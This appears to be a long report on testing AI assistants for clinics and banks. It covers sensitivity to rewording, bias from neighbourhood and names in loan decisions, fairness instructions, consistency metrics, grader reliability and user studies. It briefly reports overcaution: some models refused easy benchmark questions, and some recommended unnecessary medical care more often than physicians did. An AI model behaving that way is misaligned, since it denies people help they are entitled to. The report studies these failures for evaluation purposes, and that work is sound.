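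In *The Medium is the Message*, the changes led models to recommend too little care. But in *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used mostly different models and measured errors differently. The clinic needs to count shifts toward both too little and too much care.

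### When one answer determines the investment advice

Even a relevant detail can have too much influence on financial advice. An adviser should consider how much risk a client is willing to take, but people don't always answer that question the same way. In an American survey of the same people in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 800 of these households. Each model received a household's age, education, income and wealth from 2007, first with the 2007 answer about risk and then with the 2009 answer, and had to recommend what share of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

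When only the risk answer changed, the average shift in the recommended share ranged from 10.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 16.3 for Mistral Large 4. Repeating the same prompt moved the share by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The averages include households that gave the same answer both times. For households that changed their answer, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points, or $24,000 to $35,000 for someone with $100,000 to invest.

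Rewording the prompt barely affected the swing. Telling the model to act in the client's best interest, writing the profile in the client's own voice, and asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash each changed a model's swing by between −1.4 and +2.5 points. Every version still contained the client's answer, and the models relied on it heavily. When 100 test clients rated their willingness to take risks at 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age or wealth.

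Some response is justified, because a client who has become more cautious should get more cautious advice. How much depends on how reliably the answer measures the client's attitude. Bakshi and colleagues estimated this with a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here, ρ is the answer's reliability, estimated at 0.47 from the correlation between the two surveys. R² is the share of the variation in answers that other facts about the household can predict, 0.21. This gives λ = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33. Suppose answers run from 1 to 4, and a client's age, income and wealth predict an answer of 2. If the client answers 3, the best estimate of the client's attitude is 2 + 0.33 × 1 = 2.33, so the advice should move only a third as far as it would if the answer were exact.

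The models' swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as this standard allows. However, the standard treats every change between the surveys as noise, and the 2008 financial crisis gave some people a good reason to change their minds. It also assumes that a model would respond to the client's true attitude as it does to an answer it is told is very reliable. If the answer's reliability were 0.8, higher than the researchers had seen for any single question, six models would still swing 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the standard allows, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would roughly meet it.

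Telling the models that such answers are unreliable reduced the swing for most of them, but it also moved clients who had said they would take no risk towards a typical portfolio. The models now advised these clients to put 22% of their money in stocks, up from 4%, even though how much risk to take was the clients' decision.

Asking the client about a conflicting answer worked better. In a scripted test, the client gave an answer one level away from the one on file. An adviser who responded immediately changed the stock share by an average of 33.5 points. When the adviser first asked about the difference and the client said it was a mistake, the shift fell to 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the adviser still adjusted the advice fully. Real clients will often reply less clearly than the scripted ones.

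### Neighbourhoods and mortgage decisions

The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids mortgage lenders to discriminate by race, but a model could break that rule without seeing an applicant's race if it responds to the applicant's neighbourhood.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026), an audit, tested this with real applications that lenders had denied in 2023, taken from the records American lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Each application came from an area with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a copy with the same income, loan and debts but changed the location to a mostly White area of the same city region with a similar relative income. They created 8,373 pairs from five states.

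Four small open models had to approve or deny each application and choose from nine standard reasons for any denial. The prompt included the percentage of minority residents in the area. Three of the models denied the original applications, from minority areas, significantly more often than the copies. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied about 55% of the originals and 34% of the copies.

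The researchers then added fairness instructions to the system prompt. One told the model to use only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood. Another told it to act as a fair-lending examiner and described decisions influenced by neighbourhood demographics as illegal. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

| Model | No fairness instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
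|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

No instruction helped every model. A milder instruction, which asked for fair, unbiased and lawful decisions, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

Mistral denied the two versions at almost the same rate, but its stated reasons also differed. It gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of denials in New York's Hispanic areas and only 7.7% of denials for the matching copies. An applicant can respond to "debt-to-income ratio" by paying off a debt, but an applicant given "Other" can't tell what to change or dispute. American rules also require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

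Fairness instructions made this disparity more common. Without an instruction, models used "Other" significantly more often for the minority area in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. This rose to 35 with the general request for fairness and to 29 with the examiner role. A bank that checked only approval rates would have counted the instruction that more than halved Llama 3.1's denial gap as a success. But with that instruction, the model also cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

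The study probably overstates the effect a neighbourhood would have if the lender had a full file. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the models had less financial evidence to outweigh the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a chat format that the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the effect of instructions in the system prompt. Each pair differed in the area's relative income as well as its racial make-up, though the matching kept the income difference small.

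### Earlier results with simple instructions

Earlier work was more encouraging. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) cite a 2023 paper by Ganguli and colleagues as evidence that sufficiently capable models can follow an instruction not to discriminate. Bhansali's team tested a similar idea on six leading models, using two invented epilepsy cases. Each case had two versions, one describing a well-off man and the other a poor woman with the same symptoms.

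Asking the models to disregard irrelevant facts narrowed the gap in correct diagnoses from 45 to 27 points and the gap in correct treatment from 25 to 8 points. Gemini 3 Pro went from diagnosing none of the poor woman's cases correctly to diagnosing all of them correctly. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from diagnosing 30% of her cases correctly to none, while still diagnosing all of the man's correctly.

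Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap in diagnosis, but only because it got every answer wrong. A paired test can therefore show that a model treats two patients equally even when it treats both badly.

The two versions also differed in sex, birthplace, occupation and clothing, so the experiment can't identify which detail mattered. Some may be relevant. The woman in the diagnosis case came from Mexico, where a tapeworm infection that can cause seizures is more common than in the United States, although her normal brain scan made that infection unlikely. A model instructed to ignore irrelevant facts must still determine which ones are irrelevant.

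### Equal approval rates with bias inside the model

A model can pass a paired test and still be easy to push into discrimination. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was more common among Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 favouring the Black-associated name.

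The researchers then found that the model's internal states differed between the two groups of names. The difference grew through most of the model, then almost disappeared at the end. When they magnified this difference and added it partway through the calculation, nearly all the approvals they tested for White-associated names became denials. Shifting the internal states in the opposite direction rarely turned denials into approvals. Certain prompts that didn't mention race, or a small amount of extra training, could also make the model treat the groups differently.

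The experiment magnified the signal well beyond what a normal application would produce, so it doesn't show that Gemma discriminates in ordinary use. But it gives the bank a reason to repeat its paired tests whenever it edits the prompt or retrains the model, because the original result may no longer hold.

A good result with names doesn't rule out a problem with addresses. Llama 3.1 8B also treated the two groups of names alike in Tripathy and Buckmann's test, yet it had the largest gaps in the neighbourhood audit. The prompts in the two tests differed in other ways too, including whether they gave a credit score.

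### Telling a model to ignore a detail or removing it

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared instructing models to be fair with removing race and gender from the prompt. Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5 7B to make 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. Each model also decided the same cases without those details.

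The researchers compared each answer with the one the model gave without those details. They measured the difference in the logarithm of the odds of "yes", a scale on which a shift of 3.85 would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 98%.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

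The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the models gave without the details. They also made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" overall. A lender that checked only the gap between groups could miss that the instructions had loosened its standards for everyone. Not every large shift changed a decision, because a move from 99% to 99.99% also counts as large on this scale.

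Details such as race and gender have to be removed before the model reads the file. In another test, the researchers supplied a copy without these details but left the original earlier in the conversation. The models' answers were still far from those they gave when they had never seen the details. Having the model remove the details itself is also risky. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender and let it send an edited case to a fresh copy of itself, a third of the edited cases still contained gendered pronouns.

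Neither approach catches everything:

| Approach | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | The model may still use the detail, move the disparity into its reasons, or change its decisions for everyone. |
| Removing the detail | Other facts may reveal it, and the model may lose information it needs. |

Even after a bank deletes personal details from a prompt, a customer's name, first language or payment to a church can reveal them. In medicine, removing a patient's sex could hide the need for a pregnancy test. Removal is therefore better for details that should never affect the decision, such as the racial make-up of an area. When a detail matters only in some cases, the organisation has to keep it and test how the model uses it.

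### Changes to the two assistants

The bank's software can delete neighbourhood demographics and replace each person's name with a label, such as "Person 1", before the model reads the file. Each person needs the same label throughout so that the model can still detect a payslip belonging to somebody else. The bank should keep the original details in a separate system, because it needs them to check for gaps between groups.

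Its paired tests should compare the whole form. The income and debts should be identical in both versions, and so should the number of missing documents and questions for the officer. The loan assistant doesn't approve or deny anything, so bias is more likely to appear as an extra question or a vague remark in the explanation. To reduce vague remarks, the bank could add this to the prompt:

> For every question, concern or referral, name the document or missing fact that led to it. Do not write "other" or "general concerns".

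The clinic should keep age and sex in the record because they often affect medical advice. Its software can remove extra spaces, but it shouldn't correct spelling automatically, since that could turn one drug's name into another's. The clinic could add these lines to the patient-message assistant's prompt:

> Judge urgency from the symptoms, their timing and the patient's record. Do not lower the urgency because a message is emotional, hesitant or badly typed. If the patient's age, sex or background changes the advice, explain why in the note to the clinician. If the message is too confused to follow, set the urgency to "unclear".

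The last line is there because confused writing can be a symptom, for example of a stroke or low blood sugar, and "unclear" alerts a person immediately. The clinic can then test the new instructions by copying real messages, adding typing errors or a more dramatic tone to the copies, and comparing the urgency and advice given for each version. If the instructions reduce one kind of change but cause more under-triage, the clinic should remove or rewrite them.

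## Testing a prompt before it is used

The clinic and the bank have added instructions to their prompts for many reasons. An instruction that prevents one error can cause another, so each organisation has to test its finished prompt as a whole before patients or applicants depend on it.

### The test procedure

The clinic could test the patient-message assistant in eight steps:

1. Freeze everything that can affect an answer: the model's exact version, the prompt, the settings, the advice sheets and the software that reads the output.
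2. Collect two sets of cases. One is a random sample of past messages. The other contains rare dangerous cases, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, which a random sample would mostly miss. Set aside part of each, and keep it from anyone who edits the prompt.
3. Have clinicians write down what each reply must and must not contain, and how severe each error would be, before they see any drafts.
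4. Write several versions of each message that keep its meaning, and have a clinician who didn't write them check them.
5. Run every version several times.
6. Mix the drafts from all the prompts, remove the labels, and have clinicians grade them without knowing which prompt produced which draft.
7. Compare the results with those of a one-sentence prompt and with the replies that clinicians send now.
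8. Run the winning prompt once on the cases set aside in step 2. If it fails and the team edits it, the next final test needs new cases.

The bank can follow the same steps with past loan files. Grading is easier for the bank because a program can compare most fields with figures that officers have already checked.

Freezing the model can be difficult because a vendor may update it without changing its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's leading models, warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. Less than three weeks after publishing the report, OpenAI corrected the new model's health scores because it had misconfigured the tests. A clinic that saves its settings with its results can trace such a mistake and rerun the test.

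A clinic can test a long prompt by comparing it with a one-sentence prompt, such as "Draft a reply to this patient's message for a clinician to check." If the long prompt does no better, the clinic can drop most of it.

Current practice is harder to represent fairly in a test. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered health questions in writing with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers, rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians' own, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. But doctors don't usually write chat-style answers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* objected about an earlier comparison. A clinic can avoid this problem by comparing the model's answers with replies its clinicians have already sent,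 after removing names and signatures.

### Accuracy across different wordings

Suppose the clinic tests 100 cases, each in five wordings: the original, one with typing errors, one hesitant, one dramatic and one very short. For each message, the assistant has to decide whether the patient needs care that day. Four measures summarise the results:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | The average accuracy of the five wordings |
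| Worst-wording accuracy | The accuracy of the wording that does worst |
| Flip rate | The share of cases in which the decision changes between wordings |
| Share correct under every wording | The share of cases in which all five decisions are right |

Now suppose the assistant is 90% accurate with each wording. It makes ten errors per wording, or 50 in all, but these could fall on the same ten cases every time or on 50 different cases:

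| Measure | Same ten cases fail | Different cases fail each time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Worst-wording accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 50% |
| Share correct under every wording | 90% | 50% |

If a model is 90% accurate with each of five wordings of a prompt, the share of test cases it gets right with all five can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If errors with one wording were independent of errors with the others, that share would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

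Each patient writes only one version, so either assistant would make about ten wrong decisions in 100 real messages if the five styles were equally common. However, the clinic should respond differently to the two patterns of error. If the same ten cases always fail, clinicians can look for a common cause, such as a missing advice sheet. If the failures depend on wording, a change of style could lead to a wrong decision for half of the patients, and the clinic can't identify the difficult cases from the original messages alone.

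Worst-wording accuracy, the score on the wording an assistant handles worst, is useful when one style causes most of the errors. An assistant that scores 95% with each of four wordings and 70% with a fifth, hesitant wording averages 90%, but it makes the wrong decision for three in ten patients who write hesitantly.

The share of questions a model answers correctly under every wording can't rise as wordings are added, so a fair comparison of two prompts needs the same number of wordings and runs for each. As in the paired tests, the clinic also needs a baseline from identical runs. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model agreed in 276 of 284 comparisons, or 97.2%. When the questions were reworded, consistency ranged from 67% to 93% across ten models. However, the rewording experiment used only 15 questions, so each counted for almost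 seven percentage points, and the benchmark's published code can't reproduce the figures.

### How consistency compares with accuracy in current models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both kinds of variation in 18 recent models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

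Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right in four runs each, which means 16 correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six runs, the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, are all correct is:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. With five correct runs out of six, the result is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, although the model is right 83% of the time on a single try. The group's score is the product of the results for its four questions.

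| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on one try and by 29 points on the strict measure. A few of Claude's failures were refusals to answer, which Kelly and colleagues counted as wrong.

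Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeating one wording would reveal only the unstable answers. Trying each wording once would reveal many of the consistent failures but miss some of the unstable answers, so the clinic has to do both.

Testing a single wording would miss most of these problems. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. A tester who picked one question at random from such a group would have a three-in-four chance of seeing no failures.

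These percentages aren't estimates of how often a clinic's assistant will fail, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. Some variants changed the correct answer, so the test covered closely related questions as well as different wordings. Four people tried one question from each group, and 90.8% of their answers were right.

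The model's reasoning setting also mattered. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strict measure rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, while Gemini 4 Neon's stayed at about 86%. If the clinic tests its prompt at a high reasoning setting but chooses a lower one for daily use, it has to repeat the test at the lower setting.

### HealthBench and the worst of several answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, contains 5,000 conversations. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric that lists what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. Its worst-of-k measure gives more weight to occasional bad answers. The model answers each conversation k times, and the measure averages only the lowest score from each conversation. If three answers to one patient score 80, 75 and 25, their mean is 60 but the worst-of-three score is 25.

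The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average. The GPT-6 Astra report gives average HealthBench scores, so we can't tell from them whether that gap has narrowed. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, 36.6 on the benchmark's hardest conversations, and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a newer version about clinicians' own work. OpenAI believes leading models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on the original test, above which the test can no longer measure real improvement, and recommends the Professional version.

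The same report shows how answer length can change a comparison, because a longer answer has more chances to earn points from a rubric. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and scored 58.4, while GPT-6 Astra's averaged 1,760 and scored 56.9. OpenAI then adjusts for length by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for answers below 2,000. After the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5.

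The clinic's new prompt asks for every action the patient needs to take, so it will probably produce longer drafts than the one-sentence prompt. The clinic should record the length of the drafts and check whether the extra text contains necessary advice.

### How many cases a safety limit needs

An assistant can make no severe errors in a test and still make them in use. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 cases, that chance is about 5% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 1% the approximate upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate after a test of 300 cases with no severe errors.

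Under the rule of three, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/n after n independent cases without an error. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The clinic's limit on severe errors was 0.1% of drafts if clinicians catch nine out of ten of these errors, and 0.02% if they catch only half. Confirming the 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 cases without a severe error, and confirming the 0.02% limit takes about 15,000. If one severe error occurs, confirming the 0.1% limit takes about 4,750 cases in total.

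Few clinics can grade that many drafts, but testing dangerous cases separately reduces the number needed. Suppose 1% of messages, or 100 in 10,000, describe an emergency. A random sample of 3,000 messages would contain only about 30 emergencies. If the clinic instead tests 300 different emergencies and the assistant misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1% of emergencies, or about one missed emergency in 10,000 messages.

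This calculation works only if the test emergencies resemble the ones the clinic will receive. ChatGPT Health, for example, recognised classic emergencies such as strokes in every test run but often missed worsening asthma. The clinic still needs the random sample, because a reply to an ordinary message can contain a severe error, such as recommending a dangerous drug.

Paraphrases don't count as independent cases. Sixty cases in five wordings produce 300 answers, but if the assistant handles one wording of a heart attack correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too. The clinic has sampled only 60 medical situations, so a test with no failures gives an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate. Repeated runs of the same message don't add independent cases either. The bank has a similar problem if all 300 of its loan files contain payslips from one large employer, because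 the test then shows little about how the assistant reads other payslip layouts.

### Checking the grader

Automated graders make large tests affordable, but changing the grader can affect the result more than changing the prompt. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the same answers to 500 HealthBench conversations scored 0.247 out of 1 when graded by GPT-4.1 and 0.420 when graded by the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

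A different grader may give higher scores on one test and lower scores on another. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to grade gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published for that model. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher on the full HealthBench but 6.4 points lower on a part limited to criteria that physicians had agreed on. Some of the difference may come from the answers, because the researchers generated new ones with their own settings. The clinic should grade every prompt with the same version of the same grader and not compare its scores with published ones.

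In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five small open models score 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm. They used the middle score to reduce the influence of any one model. The models often disagreed. The correlation between two models' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly.

The highest correlation was between the strictest grader, Gemma 3 27B, and the most lenient, Ministral 14B. Their scores put the answers in a fairly similar order but differed on how bad the answers were. A grader like this may help a clinic compare two prompts, but it can't show whether either prompt meets a fixed limit on severe errors.

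Taking the middle score protects against one unusual grader, but not against a mistake that most graders share. Ministral also wrote all the answers, so its scores may have been biased in their favour. The panel flagged 13.4% of the answers to American medical licensing questions as critical, but no physician checked these judgements. An answer counted as critical if its middle score was 0.4 or higher, even though the scoring instructions described anything up to 0.5 as acceptable. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that this mismatch may have caused false alarms.

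A detailed rubric makes grading more dependable. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a model that graded each answer with one overall score tended to score too high and did not penalise unsafe advice enough. But even a rubric written by physicians can miss a dangerous error if none of its items covers it.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested grading rubrics by planting errors in medical answers. Software changed only one detail in each answer, such as a dose or a diagnosis, and a grader scored both versions with the same rubric. The scores often didn't change. In one example, an answer with a dose 100 times too high scored the same as the safe original. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of answers and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

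In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false answers, items that checked specific facts were the most useful. When Farrow and colleagues removed them, the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding items for known types of error caught more of the planted errors but also flagged some of the original answers.

The clinic can check its own grader in the same way. It could take 100 approved drafts, delete the instruction to call an ambulance from some and change a dose in others, then mix them with unchanged drafts. The clinic can then count the errors the grader misses in the altered drafts and the false alarms it raises on the unchanged ones. If the grader catches only half of the planted severe errors, a test of 300 cases in which it finds no severe errors puts the upper bound on the severe error rate at about 2% instead of 1%. Clinicians should still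 grade all the dangerous cases themselves, along with a random sample of the drafts that the grader passed.

### Tests that make a prompt look better than it is

A prompt can also do well because the test repeats the cases its writers had in mind. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deficiencies in clinical reasoning of LLMs in low back pain management*, collected low-scoring answers from five models and sorted the errors by type. They wrote instructions to prevent the most dangerous types, telling the model to state all safety precautions, rely on evidence, admit uncertainty and give specific details. They tested these instructions on seven questions chosen from the same pool of errors.

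With the new instructions, DeepSeek-V2.5's average safety rating rose from 3.33 to 4.24 out of 5. GPT-4o's rose by only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. These results suggest that the instructions can fix some known failures. But every question in the test had previously produced a poor answer, so the test can't show how often the instructions would help with new questions or whether they would make good answers worse. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may have exaggerated the benefit.

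The researchers generated new answers with the original prompt for comparison. This matters because an unusually bad answer tends to be followed by a better one, even if the new instructions do nothing. But each model answered each question only once per prompt, and it answered all seven in one conversation, where earlier answers could affect later ones. Having several specialists rate the same answer does not make up for having only seven questions. Several of the improvements were highly significant in the main analysis, but the confidence intervals for all the standardised effect sizes included zero.

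Trying many prompts on the same cases creates a similar problem. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 100 cases, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90% and makes its errors independently. The best of the 20 will typically score about 95% by luck alone. If the team relies on that score, it will expect about half as many errors as the prompt will actually make. The team can avoid this bias by scoring the chosen prompt on cases that weren't used to select it.

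A recent study may still test old models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) appeared in June 2026 and concludes that small changes in wording can alter clinical advice, but it tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are several generations old. It also tested ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, which mainly turn text into numbers for tasks such as classification and aren't designed to write replies. Differences between these two models and the chatbots may come from how the models work rather than from their medical training.

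Some of the rewordings are also doubtful. Software replaced medical terms with others it rated as similar. In one example, it replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". If the answer then changes, the model may be responding to a different question. The paper's results therefore can't be used to predict how a current model will behave.

### What a report should include

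Two reporting guidelines for medical research can help readers find such problems. Under one of them, TRIPOD-LLM, researchers should explain how they designed, edited and selected their prompts, and what data they used to develop them. They should also report the model's version and settings such as temperature.

According to MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist for studies of accuracy, authors should report the exact wording of their prompts, how many times they asked each question, how they handled differing answers, and whether they started a new conversation for each question. If they tested and revised the prompt, they should describe how. They should also state whether the test data were independent of the data used to develop the model or the prompt.

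Luo and colleagues reported most of these details, so readers can tell that the test questions came from the error pool and that each model answered all seven in one conversation. A report that follows both guidelines can still describe a weak test, but it gives readers enough information to judge the result.

If a vendor claims that its loan assistant is 99% accurate, a bank should ask for the exact prompt and settings, the number of separate loan files in the test, and the share of files the assistant got right in every run. It should also ask whether anyone changed the prompt after seeing those files.

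## When patients, clinicians and customers write the prompt

The tests described so far use prepared cases, and a trained grader or a program reads the whole answer. In real use, a patient decides which symptoms to mention, a clinician decides whether to ask a second question, and a customer decides which part of the advice to follow. An assistant that passes its tests can still fail at each of these points.

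### How people lose an answer that the model could have given

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this loss in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

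The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in these scenarios, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
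| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a language model chose the right action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the people without a model would have done so.

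Much of the loss happened before the model gave its answer. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Several users asked leading questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which narrowed what the model discussed. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

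An even larger loss came afterwards, because people often left out the relevant condition the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since a person who lists one condition has fewer chances to be right than a model that lists several. Scoring the choice of action doesn't have this problem, and the gap there was still at least 12 percentage points.

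A more accurate model may not help much if patients leave out necessary facts or don't act on its advice. Suppose 70% of patients supply the necessary facts, the model gives those patients the right advice 95% of the time, and 60% of those who get the right advice act on it. Then 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 40% of all patients, receive the right advice and act on it. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would increase this to 42%, while raising the share who act on the advice to 80% would increase it to 53%.

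The study used models from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions and suggest fewer wrong conditions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, without the pain or fear of a real patient. These limitations are good reasons to repeat the study, but they don't make it safe to assume that the gap has closed.

Exam questions and simulated patients would not have revealed the problem. On exam questions about the same conditions, models scored above 80% for several scenarios in which fewer than 20% of people succeeded. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its scores across the scenarios had no relationship to those of real people. A clinic can use simulated patients to find software faults, but it needs real people to find out whether patients understand the advice.

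### What physicians did with a leading model

Physicians know which facts matter, so they should lose less information than the public. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 American generalists, using the same 100 NOHARM cases that they had given to the models. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

| Condition | What the physician could use |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | Internet search and medical references, but no AI |
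| AI-assisted | A chat window with GPT-5.4 |
| Any resource | Anything, including AI products of the physician's choice |

Every physician worked under all three conditions, so the comparison isn't skewed by one group having better doctors. Their plans scored significantly higher under both conditions that allowed AI, but the gain was modest, and physicians using AI still scored below leading models working alone.

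Of the 101 physicians, 29 never sent GPT-5.4 a message. When physicians did consult it, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Its replies often contained appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the original plans and GPT-5.4's answers, so the physicians had thought of some useful actions that were missing from the model's answers.

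Some omissions may not have been lapses, because a physician may not write down routine advice that they would give the patient anyway. But the physicians had almost the same instructions as the models, including a request to be complete.

Longer conversations were not associated with better plans, but physicians may have sent more messages about the cases they found hardest, which would hide any benefit of follow-up questions. Physicians who used AI scored higher than those who didn't, but that could be because the two groups differed in skill or had different cases.

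### A tool that does not wait for a question

Penda Health is a network of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. From February 2024, its clinicians could get feedback from a language model, at first only by clicking a button in the patient's record. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

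*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda rebuilt the AI Consult tool. The new version ran whenever a clinician finished an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and returned one of three colours. Green meant no concern. Yellow showed a bell that the clinician could open or ignore, and red opened a warning they had to acknowledge before continuing.

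The prompt contained facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines, a definition of each category and examples of green, yellow and red responses. Penda used these examples to control how often alerts appeared. It told the model to give a red alert when vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, were missing. An early version also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable but so frequent that Penda relaxed the rule. After feedback from clinicians, Penda stopped the model from asking for tests that the clinics didn't offer.

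Other problems had little to do with wording:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Advice arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient | The tool ran as soon as the clinician left a field |
| Acknowledging one alert set off another | Engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering the tool |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | A green tick showed that the check had finished |
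| Replies slowed down when many clinicians used the tool | Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds |

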